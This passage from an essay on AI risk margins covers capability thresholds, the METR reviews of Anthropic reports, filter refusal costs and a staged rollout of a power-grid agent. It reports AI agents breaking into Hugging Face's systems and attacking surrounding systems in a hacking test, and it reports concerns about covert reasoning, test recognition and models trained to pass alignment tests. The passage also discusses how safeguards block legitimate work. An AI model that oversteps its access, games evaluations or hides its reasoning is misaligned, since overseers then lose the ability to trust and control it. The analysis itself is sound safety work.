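Both models have the same risk today. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises a hundredfold in the first row and only doubles in the second. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the UK institute's hardest network shows that ability can rise this suddenly. An estimate that depends on the model's limited ability therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer should redo it before giving people wide access to a more capable model, even inside the company.

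When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, its agreement also depended on the model's limited ability. METR thought Claude Opus 4 could be doing some misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Models have become much more capable since then.

In the August report, Anthropic also has to show that the models are as limited as they look. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to reason towards a harmful goal without revealing it. Mowshowitz notes, and Anthropic concedes in the report, that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic lists other ways the report could be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or that models might recognise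 tests more often than it believes.

Automated research poses a more ordinary measurement problem. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic still concluded that its models were below the threshold, but with less confidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

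METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, but the additional access didn't remove the doubt, because much of the data had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning.

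Anthropic treats doubt about whether a model has crossed a biology threshold as a reason to assume that it has, but when it had doubts about a model's capacity for automated research, it decided that the model was still below the threshold. The stakes differ, but a consistent rule would specify how probable a crossing must be in each case before the company acts.

### The cost of being careful

A large margin stops some people from doing useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that seem unrelated to hacking. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A margin can also increase the danger if a safeguard prevents a hospital from finding a flaw in its network before criminals do.

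Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a set of filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. That is 3,800 extra refusals in a million requests. If ten of those million came from people trying to make a weapon, and the filters caught all ten, they would still refuse about 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may be justified for preventing biological weapons, but it would not be for minor harms.

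Delay is a more visible form of margin. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. These delays gave staff time to isolate the training systems and improve monitoring, but they also gave competitors time to catch up, which is why Anthropic doubts that one company can keep a large margin alone.

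Repeated precautions can also lead people to ignore warnings. But if a developer acts whenever there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, nine in ten of its alarms should be unnecessary, so a run of false alarms doesn't prove that the margin is too wide. Publishing the probability with each classification would let outsiders compare the number of false alarms with the number the developer expected.

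The case for accepting these costs is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. A company can remove an unnecessary filter next month, but it can't recall a pathogen, or a model whose parameters anyone can download. For damage that people can repair, a developer can compare the costs directly. A safeguard is worth keeping while:

chance of harm × cost of harm × share the safeguard prevents > cost of the safeguard

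As an invented example, suppose a major outage would cost the grid company $200 million and an operator on duty would prevent half of the outages the agent would otherwise cause. Suppose also that keeping an operator on duty costs $1.8 million a year in ordinary conditions and $0.2 million in unusual ones, such as storms. By the builders' figures, the average risk from the agent's mistakes is about 0.2% in ordinary conditions and 3.3% in unusual ones, so the operator saves about $0.2 million and $3.3 million a year, respectively. The company should keep the operator for unusual conditions but could drop the cover in ordinary ones, reducing its margin only there.

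### When a margin can shrink

A margin should shrink when new evidence makes the danger less likely, but much of the evidence collected after a release doesn't do that. If nobody misuses a model while its filters are on, that is evidence that the model is safe with filters, but it is little evidence of what would happen without them. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations can't settle this either, because contractors are a selected group that is unlikely to include many people looking for a weapon.

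The most useful evidence is a result that would probably have been different if the model were dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over a biological threshold. It then runs a trial in which novices get no benefit from the model. If a safe model would produce this result 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to about 10%. But suppose the trial used a much older model, so that the same result would appear 60% of the time even if the new one were dangerous. The chance then falls only to about 24%. (These numbers are invented.)

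The same reasoning applies to tests of behaviour. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI built the test after the incident, while it was training Astra to respect limits, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody had in mind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. A developer could keep some tests secret from the teams that train its models and give those results more weight.

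If nobody has found a much better way to use a model after a year of trying, developers can reduce that model's allowance for later tools, but the next model needs the full allowance again.

It isn't clear that any developer has lowered a released model's classification because later evidence showed it was below the threshold. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the stronger protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed this. In October 2025 it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without those protections, but that was a new decision about a weaker model. In 2026 it also treated Mythos 5, then its most capable model, as able to help with known kinds of weapon. OpenAI plans to make Astra's safeguards less disruptive and to widen access, but it can do both without changing the model's Critical rating.

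Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But the standard of evidence should be high, especially when a release depends on the decision, and a developer should sometimes follow a rule it believes is mistaken, even at a real disadvantage. The simplest protection is to write down what evidence would justify a smaller margin before anyone collects it.

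### A staged release for the grid agent

The grid company can do this by giving the agent control in stages. It can't wait for a long enough record without outages, because that would take 59 years. Dangerous commands are more common than outages, so they provide evidence sooner.

Suppose there is one ice storm a year, and the protective equipment would fail to contain one in five dangerous commands sent during a storm. Equipment failures and mistakes in ordinary conditions already account for 0.5 percentage points of risk, which leaves 4.5 for storms. The agent can therefore have at most a 22.5% chance of sending a dangerous command in any one storm. By the earlier formula for an upper bound, 12 storms without a dangerous command would show this with 95% confidence. The company has recordings of two, so it asks other companies with similar grids for ten more. (It deals with hijacking separately,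 using the 8-hour trigger.)

| Stage (invented numbers) | What the agent does | It moves on after | It goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads live and recorded data, with no control | 12 recorded storms without a dangerous command | |
| 2 | Controls one small power station | One real ice storm without a dangerous command | It sends a dangerous command |
| 3 | Balances the grid, with operators on duty in unusual conditions | Three more real storms without a dangerous command | It sends a dangerous command |
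| 4 | Balances the grid unattended | | It causes an outage, or criminals' AI reaches the 8-hour trigger |

If the agent reaches the last stage, it will have been through 16 storms, and the upper bound on its total risk will have fallen to about 3.9%. This figure counts a recorded storm as equal to a real one, which is generous because a recording doesn't change in response to the agent's commands. Engineers can judge the agent's first unusual decision but not what would have happened next. The company could give recordings less weight and require more of them.

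Engineers should judge whether a command was dangerous without knowing whether the agent or a human operator sent it. If the builders replace the underlying model, the new version starts again at the first stage, where it can repeat the recorded storms quickly. A winter without an ice storm doesn't count towards the next stage, however well the agent performs, because the company would learn almost nothing about the conditions that worry it.
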